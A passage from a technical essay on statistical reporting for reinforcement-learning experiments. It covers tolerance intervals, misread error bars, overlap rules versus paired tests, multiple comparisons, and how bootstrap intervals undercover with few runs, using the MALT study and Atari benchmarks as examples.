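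Plotting the full distribution avoids choosing a few percentiles. Zawadzki and colleagues compared cumulative distributions, which show the share of runs at or below each reward. If one algorithm has the higher reward at every quantile, it probabilistically dominates the other and must also have the higher mean, but a higher mean does not imply domination. For most pairs of algorithms in the study, neither dominated the other against a given opponent. The choice between such algorithms can depend on whether bad runs matter more than good ones.

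With few runs, the observed percentiles are uncertain. A tolerance interval allows for this uncertainty. It has two percentages: the share of all possible runs that it should contain and the confidence that it does. Patterson and colleagues describe the usual construction, which takes the percentiles of the sample and then widens the range by an amount that depends on the number of runs.

The simplest tolerance interval runs from the worst observed result to the best. If results vary continuously, the confidence that this range contains at least a share β of all possible runs is

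$$1-n\beta^{\,n-1}+(n-1)\beta^{\,n}$$

The confidence is the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for the runs' percentile ranks, span a distance of at least β. For β = 0.9, ten runs give a confidence of 26%, and reaching 95% takes 46 runs. With 13,200 independent runs, the sample percentiles would need almost no widening.

Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs to draw a 90% tolerance interval for DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on the Mountain Car task. The spread mattered because, in a larger sample of 1,000 agents, the mean was about −425 but the most likely result was about −450, and a smaller group scored around −250. As runs are added, a tolerance interval settles at the true spread, while a confidence interval shrinks towards a point.

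Tolerance intervals can also show differences that matter in practice. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) compared agents that reused stored experience to different degrees. The interval was much wider at the lowest setting, 1, than at 8, and narrower still at 32. The worst runs were better at the two higher settings.

### How people misread error bars

Error bars can show different quantities, even within one journal. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the 2012 volume of Nature Methods. The error bars showed standard errors in 49% of cases and standard deviations in 42%, and in 5% the articles didn't specify. Only one case showed a 95% confidence interval.

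Researchers misread these bars too. Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure until two means were just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many had severe misconceptions and did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes another test, in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Critics object to the test's method, so the 2% is weaker evidence than it looks.

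Hofman and colleagues tested the confusion most relevant to the MALT charts. They told participants they were competing in a game of sliding boulders over ice and could rent a special boulder. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw intervals of 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean, which contain about 95% of single slides. The special boulder would win 57% of the time. Participants who saw the wider intervals estimated its chance of winning at 67% on average, and those who saw confidence intervals estimated it at 86%.

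Those who saw confidence intervals were also willing to pay more for it. They would pay 80 units of the game's currency, compared with 50 for those who saw the wider intervals, when the expected benefit was 17.5. With a caption that described both kinds of interval, the amounts were closer, at 72 and 54. In a second experiment, participants drew the distributions they expected. They placed the means accurately in every condition, but those who had seen confidence intervals made the distributions too narrow.

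With 1,000 slides, the standard deviation is about 32 times the standard error. In the MALT study it is 115 times, so someone who mistakes the interval for the spread of single runs would be even further off. Expertise may not help much in avoiding this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Many participants overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty of the mean, and perceptions were more accurate when it also showed the variation in outcomes.

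Readers can still misjudge data shown in more detail if the chart is hard to read. *A New Way to Look at the Data* asked people how much two groups overlapped when the correct answer was 80%. The average estimate was 65% with means and confidence intervals, 78% with two overlaid smooth curves, and 57% with two overlaid histograms.

### Labelling the bars and showing both

A conference checklist included in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) requires authors to state whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it and which sources of variation it covers. One-standard-deviation bars are acceptable if labelled, but authors should avoid symmetric bars that extend beyond the range of possible values. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) answers the same checklist by specifying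 one standard deviation across fields of view, the separate areas seen through a microscope.

The MALT paper labels its bars and explains its intervals, so it meets most of these requirements. But its main chart shows only the standard deviations, although its main conclusion is about means. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing and engineering researchers, recommends 95% confidence intervals by default. These suit a ranking by mean reward better, but readers who see only the intervals may make the mistake that Hofman and colleagues measured.

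A confidence interval for the mean can also hide failures that matter to users. Patterson and colleagues found occasional catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff every time. More runs would narrow the interval around DQN's mean without making such agents less likely. The MALT data contain 440 similar runs, in which an algorithm chose exactly the wrong action in every recorded round. Nearly half of these runs came from fictitious play, AWESOME or meta playing itself in dispersion games.

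One chart can show both quantities, with a short thick line for the 95% interval and a long thin line from the 5th to the 95th percentile of single-run rewards. If the interval is too small to see, as it would be for Q-learning, the authors can print its endpoints beside the mean. For experiments with few runs, *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* recommends plotting every result as a dot.

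## Deciding whether one algorithm is better

Zawadzki and colleagues used a common rule for comparing two algorithms by their 95% intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the algorithm with the higher interval has the higher mean reward, and if they overlap, the comparison is undecided. By this rule, Q-learning and RVσ(t) each beat the other nine algorithms, but the comparison between the two was undecided.

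They also applied the rule to each game generator separately. A generator's best set contains the algorithm with the highest sample mean and every algorithm whose confidence interval overlaps that one's.

| Generator | Best set |
|---|---|
| Normal covariant random payoffs | Q-learning |
| Bertrand oligopoly | Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
| Cournot duopoly | AWESOME, determined, fictitious play, GSA, meta, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
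| Dispersion game | Q-learning |
| Grab the dollar | Determined, fictitious play |
| Guess two thirds of the average | AWESOME, determined, fictitious play |
| Majority voting | GSA, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |
| Minimum effort game | Determined, fictitious play, meta |
| Random symmetric action graph game | Q-learning |
| Traveler's dilemma | Fictitious play, Q-learning |
| Two-player arms race | Determined, fictitious play, meta, Q-learning |
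| War of attrition | Determined, Q-learning |
| Strategically distinct 2×2 games | AWESOME, determined, GSA, Q-learning, RVσ(t) |

Q-learning is in the best set for 10 of the 13 generators and is the only algorithm in it for three. No other algorithm is ever alone in the best set. Determined appears in seven sets and fictitious play in six. The three generators where Q-learning is alone are good evidence in its favor, because intervals this wide rarely separate by chance. The seven where it shares the set are much weaker evidence, since an algorithm's interval can overlap the leader's even when the algorithm is clearly worse.

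### How large a gap the rule requires

Suppose two algorithms have independent results and equal standard errors. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its mean, so the intervals separate only when the means are at least 3.92 standard errors apart. A direct test looks at the difference between the means instead. Variances of independent means add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one mean, and a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 is enough. In general the two thresholds are

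$$1.96\,(SE_A+SE_B)\quad\text{for separate intervals and}\quad 1.96\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}\quad\text{for a direct test.}$$

The MALT study used half-size resamples, which widen every interval by another factor of √2 and raise the first threshold to 5.54 standard errors. The table gives these thresholds in units of mean reward, assuming 13,200 independent rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its last column also assumes a true gap of 2.77 standard errors.

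| Rule | Gap required, in standard errors | Gap required, in mean reward | False differences when the true means are equal | Chance of detecting the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 2.77 | 0.007 | 5% | 50% |
| Separate 95% intervals | 3.92 | 0.010 | 0.6% | 21% |
| Separate MALT intervals | 5.54 | 0.014 | 0.009% | 2.5% |

Simulation results match the second row. In *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from populations with the same mean overlapped in 99.5% of 10,000 trials, and 84% intervals overlapped in 95.4%. Checking whether two 84% intervals overlap is therefore close to a 5% test. Algebra gives nearly the same level, since intervals that extend 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors on each side of the mean are 83.4% intervals. This shortcut works only if the standard errors are similar. If one is much smaller than the other, the two thresholds are almost equal and ordinary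 95% intervals are about right.

The same strict rule determines the best sets, which rest on less data. Twelve of the generators supplied only about 42 games each, or roughly 920 rewards per algorithm. With a standard deviation of 0.3, an algorithm would stay in the best set unless it trailed the leader by about 0.055, whereas a direct test would exclude it at about 0.027. More data would narrow the intervals and tend to shrink the sets, so the size of a best set depends partly on the amount of data. An algorithm with more variable rewards is also more likely to be included than a steadier one with the same mean, because its interval is wider.

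Overlap therefore doesn't show that two algorithms are equal. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as false the belief that overlapping intervals mean a non-significant difference. Zawadzki and colleagues gave a similar warning about another of their tests, which compared whole reward distributions for each combination of generator and opponent. That test failed to distinguish AWESOME from Q-learning in 103 combinations, more than for any other algorithm compared with AWESOME, yet Q-learning's mean was significantly higher over the whole experiment. Some of the 103 may be real ties, but most combinations had fewer than 100 rewards per algorithm, too few to detect a modest difference.

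To conclude that two algorithms are practically equal, a researcher has to say how large a difference would matter. Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, includes this threshold in an overlap test for algorithms whose results arrive one at a time. If the two confidence intervals do not overlap, the researcher concludes that the algorithms differ. If they overlap, the researcher treats the algorithms as equal only when the intervals' combined range is no wider than a margin chosen beforehand, and otherwise collects more data.

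### Comparing like with like

The overlap rule also doesn't use the fact that all eleven algorithms played the same games against the same opponents. Zawadzki and colleagues defined a "partially specified match" as a game, an opponent and a player role, with the other player left blank. They wrote that if two algorithms fill the same blank, any difference in reward comes from the algorithms themselves, including their random choices. The MALT data contain 13,200 partially specified matches, and every algorithm played each of them once.

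An invented example with five blanks shows what the shared conditions are worth.

| Game, opponent and role | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The results are too noisy to show which algorithm is better if they are treated as two unrelated groups. Each algorithm's rewards range from below 0.25 to at least 0.9, and the standard error of the difference between the means is 0.20. But almost all of that variation comes from conditions that were good or bad for both algorithms. The mean of the five paired differences has a standard error of only 0.007, and its t interval runs from 0.020 to 0.060.

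*FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, states the general formula for the variance of a mean difference over M matched results:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}}{M}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two algorithms tend to do well in the same conditions. The covariance term is absent for unmatched results. If both algorithms have the same standard deviation σ and their rewards have correlation ρ, the formula reduces to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/M. A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the variance to a fifth of its unmatched value, the same reduction as making five times as many unmatched runs.

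To bootstrap a paired comparison, the researcher subtracts one algorithm's result from the other's within each pair, then resamples the differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a short program that keeps the pairs together by drawing one list of positions and applying it to both algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes an unpaired version that resamples each algorithm's results separately and then subtracts the means. The unpaired version would ignore the matching in the MALT data.

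Pairing widens the interval when one algorithm does well on the games where the other does badly, because the covariance between their scores is negative. The paired interval is still the correct one for algorithms that played the same games. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* found that pairing reduced variance in a simulated economy when outcomes under the same seed were positively correlated, but it tested only one simulator and one kind of intervention.

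Matching seeds also requires some care in programming. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with neural networks of different sizes, both started from seed 0. The larger network uses more random numbers during setup, so the agents begin the task in different places despite the shared seed. Giving the agent and the environment separate random-number generators solves this. In their comparison of DQN with another algorithm on Mountain Car, the two learning curves looked nearly identical early on, but a plot of the paired differences was clearer.

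### The gap between Q-learning and RVσ(t)

Q-learning leads RVσ(t) by 0.004. Whether this gap is distinguishable from zero depends on the correlation between the two algorithms' rewards in identical conditions, which the paper does not report. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.30 for both algorithms. The z value is the gap divided by its standard error, and a z beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

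| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 0.0037 | 1.1 | −0.0032 to 0.0112 |
| 0.6 | 0.0023 | 1.7 | −0.0006 to 0.0086 |
| 0.8 | 0.0017 | 2.4 | 0.0008 to 0.0072 |

The result becomes significant at a correlation of about 0.7. Correlations that high are plausible, since both algorithms adapt towards actions with high rewards and some payoff tables give high rewards to every player, but only the raw data could show whether the correlation is that high. Rounding also matters, because means reported as 0.714 and 0.710 could differ by anywhere from 0.003 to 0.005, which puts z between 1.8 and 3.0 in the last row.

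These calculations treat the 13,200 differences as independent, but many of them share a game or an opponent. Resampling whole games deals with the dependence from shared games. So Zawadzki and colleagues were right not to declare a winner, though the overlap of two intervals was a poor reason.

### Fifty-five comparisons and one winner

Eleven algorithms form 11 × 10/2 = 55 pairs. If all eleven had the same true mean, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 2.75 false differences on average. The chance of at least one would be about 68% if the estimated means were independent and normally distributed. This is lower than the 94% for 55 independent tests because the pairs share algorithms.

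The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of comparisons. With 55 pairs, each test uses a 0.09% level instead of 5%, which raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.32. Q-learning's lead over RVσ(t) would then need a correlation of about 0.89 to be significant.

The MALT intervals are too wide, which happens to protect against false differences arising from many comparisons. If results are independent, their false-difference rate of 0.009% per pair adds up to less than 0.5% over all 55 pairs. The MALT rule requires a gap of 5.54 standard errors, more than the 4.69 that a Bonferroni-corrected test of unpaired means would need. The number of comparisons therefore does not undermine the finding that Q-learning and RVσ(t) both beat the other nine algorithms, although dependence between games could still weaken it.

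A researcher can also make fewer comparisons. Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing one algorithm as the comparator and plotting every other algorithm's difference from it, which would reduce 55 comparisons to ten. But the researcher has to choose the comparator before seeing the results. Among eleven equally good algorithms, the one with the highest sample mean leads by luck, and its mean is too high by 1.59 standard errors on average. In the MALT study, with a standard deviation of 0.3, that would be 0.0041, about the size of Q-learning's lead. Testing this algorithm against the one in last place means testing the largest of the 55 differences, so the chance of finding a false difference is still 68%.

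After picking Q-learning and RVσ(t) as finalists, an experimenter could generate another 600 games and run only the 40 ordered pairings that involve at least one of them, about a third of the original 121. The new experiment would test a single comparison chosen in advance, so it would need no correction for multiple comparisons.

Selection can also happen before the main experiment. Zawadzki and colleagues found in initial trials that RVσ(t) performed very poorly with its published settings, so they picked more aggressive ones by hand. They used a very basic implementation of Q-learning and set one of its parameters "rather arbitrarily". A different amount of tuning could easily shift either mean by more than 0.004, and a bootstrap of the final results would not include that uncertainty.

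### Significant but too small to matter

With enough runs, almost any two different algorithms will show a statistically significant difference. A gap of 0.004 is 0.4% of the payoff range, or about 40 points over 10,000 rounds in which Q-learning earns 7,140. Suppose a researcher decides that differences below 0.01 don't matter. At a correlation of 0.8, the paired interval from 0.0008 to 0.0072 excludes zero but lies below 0.01, so Q-learning would be better, but by too little to matter. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval includes zero and stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Either result would support treating the algorithms as equal in practice, which the overlap of two separate intervals cannot do.

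In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) use paired intervals in this way. They studied option-critic, which learns several sub-policies, called options, and a rule for when each one ends. They trained every version of the agent on the same 350 seeds in a small maze and computed how many steps each trained agent would need to reach the goal. They then took the differences between versions within each seed and resampled them 100,000 times to get 95% percentile intervals.

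Liu and Jing compared the learned ending rule with a version that forced every option to end after each step. With eight options, agents needed 117.4 steps under the learned rule and 122.5 under the forced one, a mean difference of −5.1 with an interval from −12.8 to 2.6. Liu and Jing call the two versions indistinguishable, but the interval is also consistent with a saving of about a tenth. As a check, they tested an agent with a single option, which it must pick again whenever it ends, so the ending rule can't affect its choice. The difference there was −0.7 steps, with an interval from −2.6 to 1.2, which indicates how much noise remains after matching the seeds.

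Adding random exploration to the sub-policies had statistically significant effects of very different sizes. With one option, it cut the average from 306.7 steps to 55.4, and all 350 seeds improved. With eight options, it made the agent 3.9 steps slower than its baseline of 56.4 (interval 2.1 to 5.7). Both intervals exclude zero, but the first effect changes what the agent can do, while the second slows it by 7%. The intervals cover only variation between training seeds, as Liu and Jing state, and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons in their account of the statistics.

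The size of a mean difference also leaves open how consistent it is. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, propose reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that algorithm X beats algorithm Y on a randomly selected task:

$$P(X>Y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(X_m>Y_m)$$

The probability of improvement ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm that is better by 0.001 on every task scores 100%. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50–70% probability of improving on earlier methods. UCB-DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating the older method it was supposed to improve on.

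### Intervals against significance tests

Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals and effect sizes, and advise against significance tests such as p < 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. Agarwal and colleagues object that a test splits results into significant and not significant, and that people take a non-significant result as proof of no effect and a significant one as proof of an important effect. When two intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference in scores.

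Patterson and colleagues also prefer an interval for the difference, because it shows how large the difference might be. They add that many people mistake the p-value for the probability that the finding is wrong. In simulations under what they consider sensible assumptions, the true error rate for a result with p = 0.05 was as high as 26%.

Other researchers want to keep significance tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) calls checks of statistical significance the first mandatory step towards reproducible science. Mathieu points out that practitioners already use interval plots to decide by eye which algorithm is better. This is an informal test with an unknown error rate.

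Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) argue in *AdaStop* that researchers also need to know when to stop collecting runs and how to control errors across many comparisons. Their test adds runs in batches until it can tell the algorithms apart or reaches a maximum number of runs, and it limits the chance of reporting even one false difference across all the comparisons. In one example, five runs of each algorithm were enough to tell SAC and PPO apart on a simulated running task.

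The two camps disagree less about the mathematics than about reporting. A 95% interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching 5% test rejects equality, so the interval contains the test's verdict and adds the plausible sizes. It can also be adjusted for multiple comparisons: with 55 pairs, Bonferroni intervals have a level of 99.91%. And switching from one method to the other does not rescue bad data. In an example by Colas and colleagues, two algorithms with the same true performance had five runs each. The test gave p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, so both methods found a difference that did not exist. (Five runs are too few for either method to keep its nominal error rate.)

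Even specialists make the kind of misreading that Agarwal and colleagues worry about. On a second task, AdaStop used its full budget of 30 runs per algorithm without separating SAC from PPO, and Mathieu and colleagues report that the two "perform equally". An interval for the difference would have shown how unequal they might still be. AdaStop is better when runs take a lot of computation and the experimenter must decide whether to do more, but it compares algorithms on one task at a time, and Mathieu and colleagues regard combining results across many games as an open problem. For a mean over 600 games, a paired interval adjusted for the number of comparisons is better.

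## Intervals from a handful of runs

The MALT study has 13,200 rewards for each algorithm, but experiments with neural networks often have only three to ten runs per game because the runs take so much computing time. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Software will compute a bootstrapped interval from only three results without any warning, but the interval is usually far too narrow.

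### Three runs of one game

Suppose an algorithm earns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in three independent runs of one game. Drawing three of these rewards with replacement gives 3³ = 27 equally likely sequences, but order doesn't affect the mean, so there are only ten different resamples.

| Mean of the resample | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
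| Sequences out of 27 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The lowest mean, 0.5, requires drawing the worst run three times, which happens in one sequence out of 27, or 3.7% of the time. Since 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile of the bootstrapped means is the worst run's reward. Likewise, the 97.5th percentile is the best run's reward. The 95% percentile interval therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the full range of the data. The interval equals the range for any three results, and a 99% interval would be identical.

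If rewards vary continuously and symmetrically around the true mean, each run is equally likely to land above or below it. This range misses the true mean only when all three runs land on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the "95%" interval has a coverage of 75%.

With n runs, the number of different resamples is $\binom{2n-1}{n}$, which is 126 for five runs and 92,378 for ten. The coarseness soon disappears, but Hesterberg's two causes of narrowness, the factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ and the missing t correction, fade more slowly. For normally distributed results, they reduce the coverage to roughly

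$$P\!\left(|T_{n-1}|<1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\right)$$

where $T_{n-1}$ follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Bootstrap standard error relative to the usual one | Multiplier needed | Approximate coverage of a 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 89% | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.09 | 93% |
| 30 | 98% | 2.05 | 94% |

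The t interval for the three rewards above goes from 0.15 to 1.18, about two and a half times the width of the percentile interval.

### Results that never turned up

The table assumes normally distributed results, but those of learning algorithms often aren't. When Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, most of the score distributions were skewed, had heavy tails or had more than one peak. A small sample can miss an important part of such a distribution, and the bootstrap can't recover it because it only resamples the observed results.

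The invented algorithm A from earlier earns 0.8 in 90% of its runs and nothing in the other 10%, so its true mean is 0.72. If every run in the sample earns 0.8, the percentile interval and the t interval both contain only the value 0.8.

| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure | Coverage of percentile interval | Coverage of t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 40% | 41% |
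| 10 | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| 30 | 4% | 95% | 96% |

With three runs, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about a quarter of the time, whichever method the researcher uses. A separate calculation better shows which failure rates the data rule out. If a fraction f of runs fail, the probability that n runs in a row succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, which is 63% after three runs, 45% after five and 26% after ten.

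Twenty runs can have the same problem. Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, trained neural networks that choose several actions at once. In one exercise from a simulated football game, a version of their method had a win rate of 100.0%, and the bootstrapped interval over 20 seeds ran from 100.0 to 100.0. The interval has no width because no seed did worse. By the calculation above, up to 14% of training runs could do worse.

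Runs can also agree by accident without being identical. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks in *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that must earn rewards without breaking safety limits. The half-width of the 95% interval for the final score averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

On two of the tasks, the intervals from three seeds were narrower than those from all twenty. The first three runs happened to have similar rewards, and the next seventeen differed from them. A researcher who stopped at three would have reported estimates that looked the most precise but were still unsettled.

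The steep drop from two seeds to three is typical of t intervals, whose multiplier falls from 12.7 to 4.3. Percentile intervals would have made accidental agreement between runs look even more convincing. For normally distributed results, a percentile interval from three runs is narrower than one from twenty about 18% of the time, compared with 3–4% for t intervals. The CRAX figures also average over eight algorithms, which should make accidental agreement rarer still. It nevertheless happened on two of the eight tasks, which suggests that most runs are alike and a few are very different. This fits Tomilin and colleagues' other observation that intervals on the hardest tasks were still about 30% of the mean at 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

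### Coverage in experiments with real algorithms

To check intervals without knowing the true mean, three studies ran algorithms far more often than usual and treated the large collection of results as the truth. Those algorithms are now outdated, but the statistical problem is the same.

To test for false differences, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running task in 2018. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of N runs and compared the groups as if they came from different algorithms. Any significant difference was false because both groups came from the same algorithm, so a test at the 5% level should have found one in 5% of the comparisons.

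With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap test produced a false difference about 10% of the time. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was only slightly above 5%. Most of the bootstrap's excess comes from its intervals being too narrow. For normally distributed results and five runs per group, the two causes of this narrowness together predict a false-difference rate of about 12%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for the bootstrap test and prefer Welch's test in any case.

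They also give an example where the bootstrap looks better. Two real variants of DDPG differed by 1,382 points on average over five runs each. The bootstrap interval excluded zero, but Welch's test gave p = 0.1, which corresponds to an interval from roughly −360 to 3,130. With ten runs each, both methods found a difference. The bootstrap detected it with fewer runs only because it requires less evidence, which also doubles its rate of false positives.

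Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage directly in 2021. They trained DER, a data-efficient version of the Atari algorithm Rainbow, 200 times on each of 26 games, or 5,200 runs of three to five hours each. From these they drew 10,000 small sets of runs, computed a 95% interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the value computed from all 200 runs.

Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20–30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and on many games coverage was still below 95% at 30 runs. For scores averaged over all 26 games, 5–10 runs per game were enough, but three runs gave intervals that were too narrow. Although BCa is more accurate in theory, the plain percentile interval did better, possibly because BCa has to estimate the skewness from the same few runs.

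This design makes coverage look slightly better than it is, because each small set is drawn from the same 200 runs used to estimate the true value. A set of 50 contains a quarter of those runs, so its mean tends to be closer to the overall mean than the mean of 50 independent runs would be. If results are normally distributed, this overlap alone would raise coverage at 50 runs from 95% to about 97.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found coverage above 95% at 50 or more runs and attributed it to their approximation of the true value. The estimate of 20–30 runs for a single game is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

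Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, avoided this overlap with a much larger collection. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic small environments. They simulated 1,000 experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm-environment pair, and computed percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples. Each interval was for an algorithm's average score over all environments, measured relative to the other algorithms. The target was for all eight intervals to contain their true values at once in 95% of the experiments.

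The intervals failed too often in small experiments when every environment was weighted equally. Jordan and colleagues write that this problem ends above 100 seeds, but the caption of their chart gives 50. They advise against relying on bootstrapped intervals with fewer than 100 seeds. Another weighting, designed so that no algorithm can come first through a lucky choice of environments, gave valid intervals from about 10 seeds, but they were too wide to separate the algorithms.

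The threshold of 50 or 100 seeds is higher than the 5–10 runs that were enough for averages over Atari games, partly because Jordan and colleagues set a harder test. To keep all eight intervals correct at once, they divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of combinations of algorithm and environment. This left only about two of the 10,000 resamples beyond each end of an interval, and a bootstrap from a few runs is least reliable in those far tails.

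If the results were normal and all environments contributed equally to the variance, the shrinkage of the standard error would cause failures in less than 1% of experiments with ten seeds. Most of the failures must therefore have other causes, such as skewed results or a few environments that dominate the variance. Scoring each algorithm relative to others may also contribute, because the scores in the denominator are estimates too.

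No single minimum number of runs suits every comparison. Five to ten runs per game can be enough for an average over many games with well-behaved results. An average that depends on rare failures can need 100 or more, as can a set of intervals that must all be correct together.

### Three runs on each of many games

Averaging over many games tends to cancel out the skewness in individual games. It also combines their estimates of spread into a more reliable one, so the t correction almost disappears. However, adding games does not remove the factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ if the bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game.

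Suppose there are M games with n runs each, and single runs of game m have a true variance of $\sigma_m^2$. The bootstrap underestimates the variance of each game's mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. The variance of the bootstrapped overall mean is therefore, on average,

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_m^2}{n}=\frac{n-1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)$$

The number of games affects the bootstrap variance only through the true variance, so the interval is too narrow by the same proportion with 10 games or 10,000. With three runs per game, each end of the interval is about 1.60 true standard errors from the mean instead of 1.96, and coverage settles at 89%. Coverage is 92% with five runs per game and 94% with ten. With one run per match, as in the MALT study, resampling within each match would give an interval of zero width.

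Ma and colleagues used this kind of bootstrap for their main comparison, with three seeds on each of 56 Atari games. They resampled the three runs of each game 50,000 times, which removes nearly all the noise from random resampling, but the intervals are still too narrow. The table shows their mean scores, scaled so that a typical human player scores 1. IMPALA is an older algorithm, and IMPALA-Macro is a version of it that chooses several actions at once. The third column gives the published interval widened by a factor of √(3/2), or about 1.22, to correct for the narrowness.

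| Algorithm | Mean and published interval | Stretched interval |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 31.33 (29.74 to 33.00) | 29.4 to 33.4 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 (17.88 to 18.15) | 17.9 to 18.2 |
| IMPALA | 16.55 (16.07 to 17.07) | 16.0 to 17.2 |

The correction changes none of the rankings. But coverage reaches 89% only if many games contribute to the uncertainty, and in this experiment a few may dominate it. The new method's mean score is 31.33 and its median is 4.09, so a few games with very high scores must account for most of the mean. If nearly all the variance came from one game, the interval would effectively depend on three runs, and its coverage would fall back towards 75%.

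A t interval for that extreme case would be about 2.7 times as wide as the published one. For the new method it would run from roughly 27 to 36, still far above IMPALA-Macro, so this problem does not change the main result. The intervals for IMPALA and IMPALA-Macro would overlap slightly, and a direct test of the difference between them would give a borderline result.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy for a single game is the t interval. It has exactly 95% coverage for normal results at any sample size, and the experiment by Colas and colleagues suggests that coverage stays fairly close to 95% for some results that aren't normal. Its width is correct even with few runs, when researchers sometimes avoid it because it is so wide or extends past the highest possible reward. They can cut the interval off at the limits of the reward scale without losing coverage, since the true mean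 can't lie outside them.

For a mean over many games, the matching standard error combines the usual sample variance $s_m^2$ of each game:

$$SE=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{n}}$$

With 56 games, three runs each and similar variances, the multiplier is 1.98, almost the same as for a large sample. If one game dominates the variance, the multiplier should be close to 4.30.

One way to correct the bootstrap is to draw n − 1 runs per resample, as Hesterberg suggests, which restores the correct standard error. Another is to use more extreme percentiles. Agarwal and colleagues remark that three runs may require a higher nominal level. For an average over many games with three runs each, the formula for the shrinkage gives the 0.8th and 99.2nd percentiles, a nominal 98.4% interval. Both corrections work well when many games contribute to the variance.

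For one game with three runs, neither repair has any effect. Hesterberg gives a formula for the percentiles to use in the expanded interval:

$$\frac{\alpha'}{2}=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}\;t_{\alpha/2,\,n-1}\right)$$

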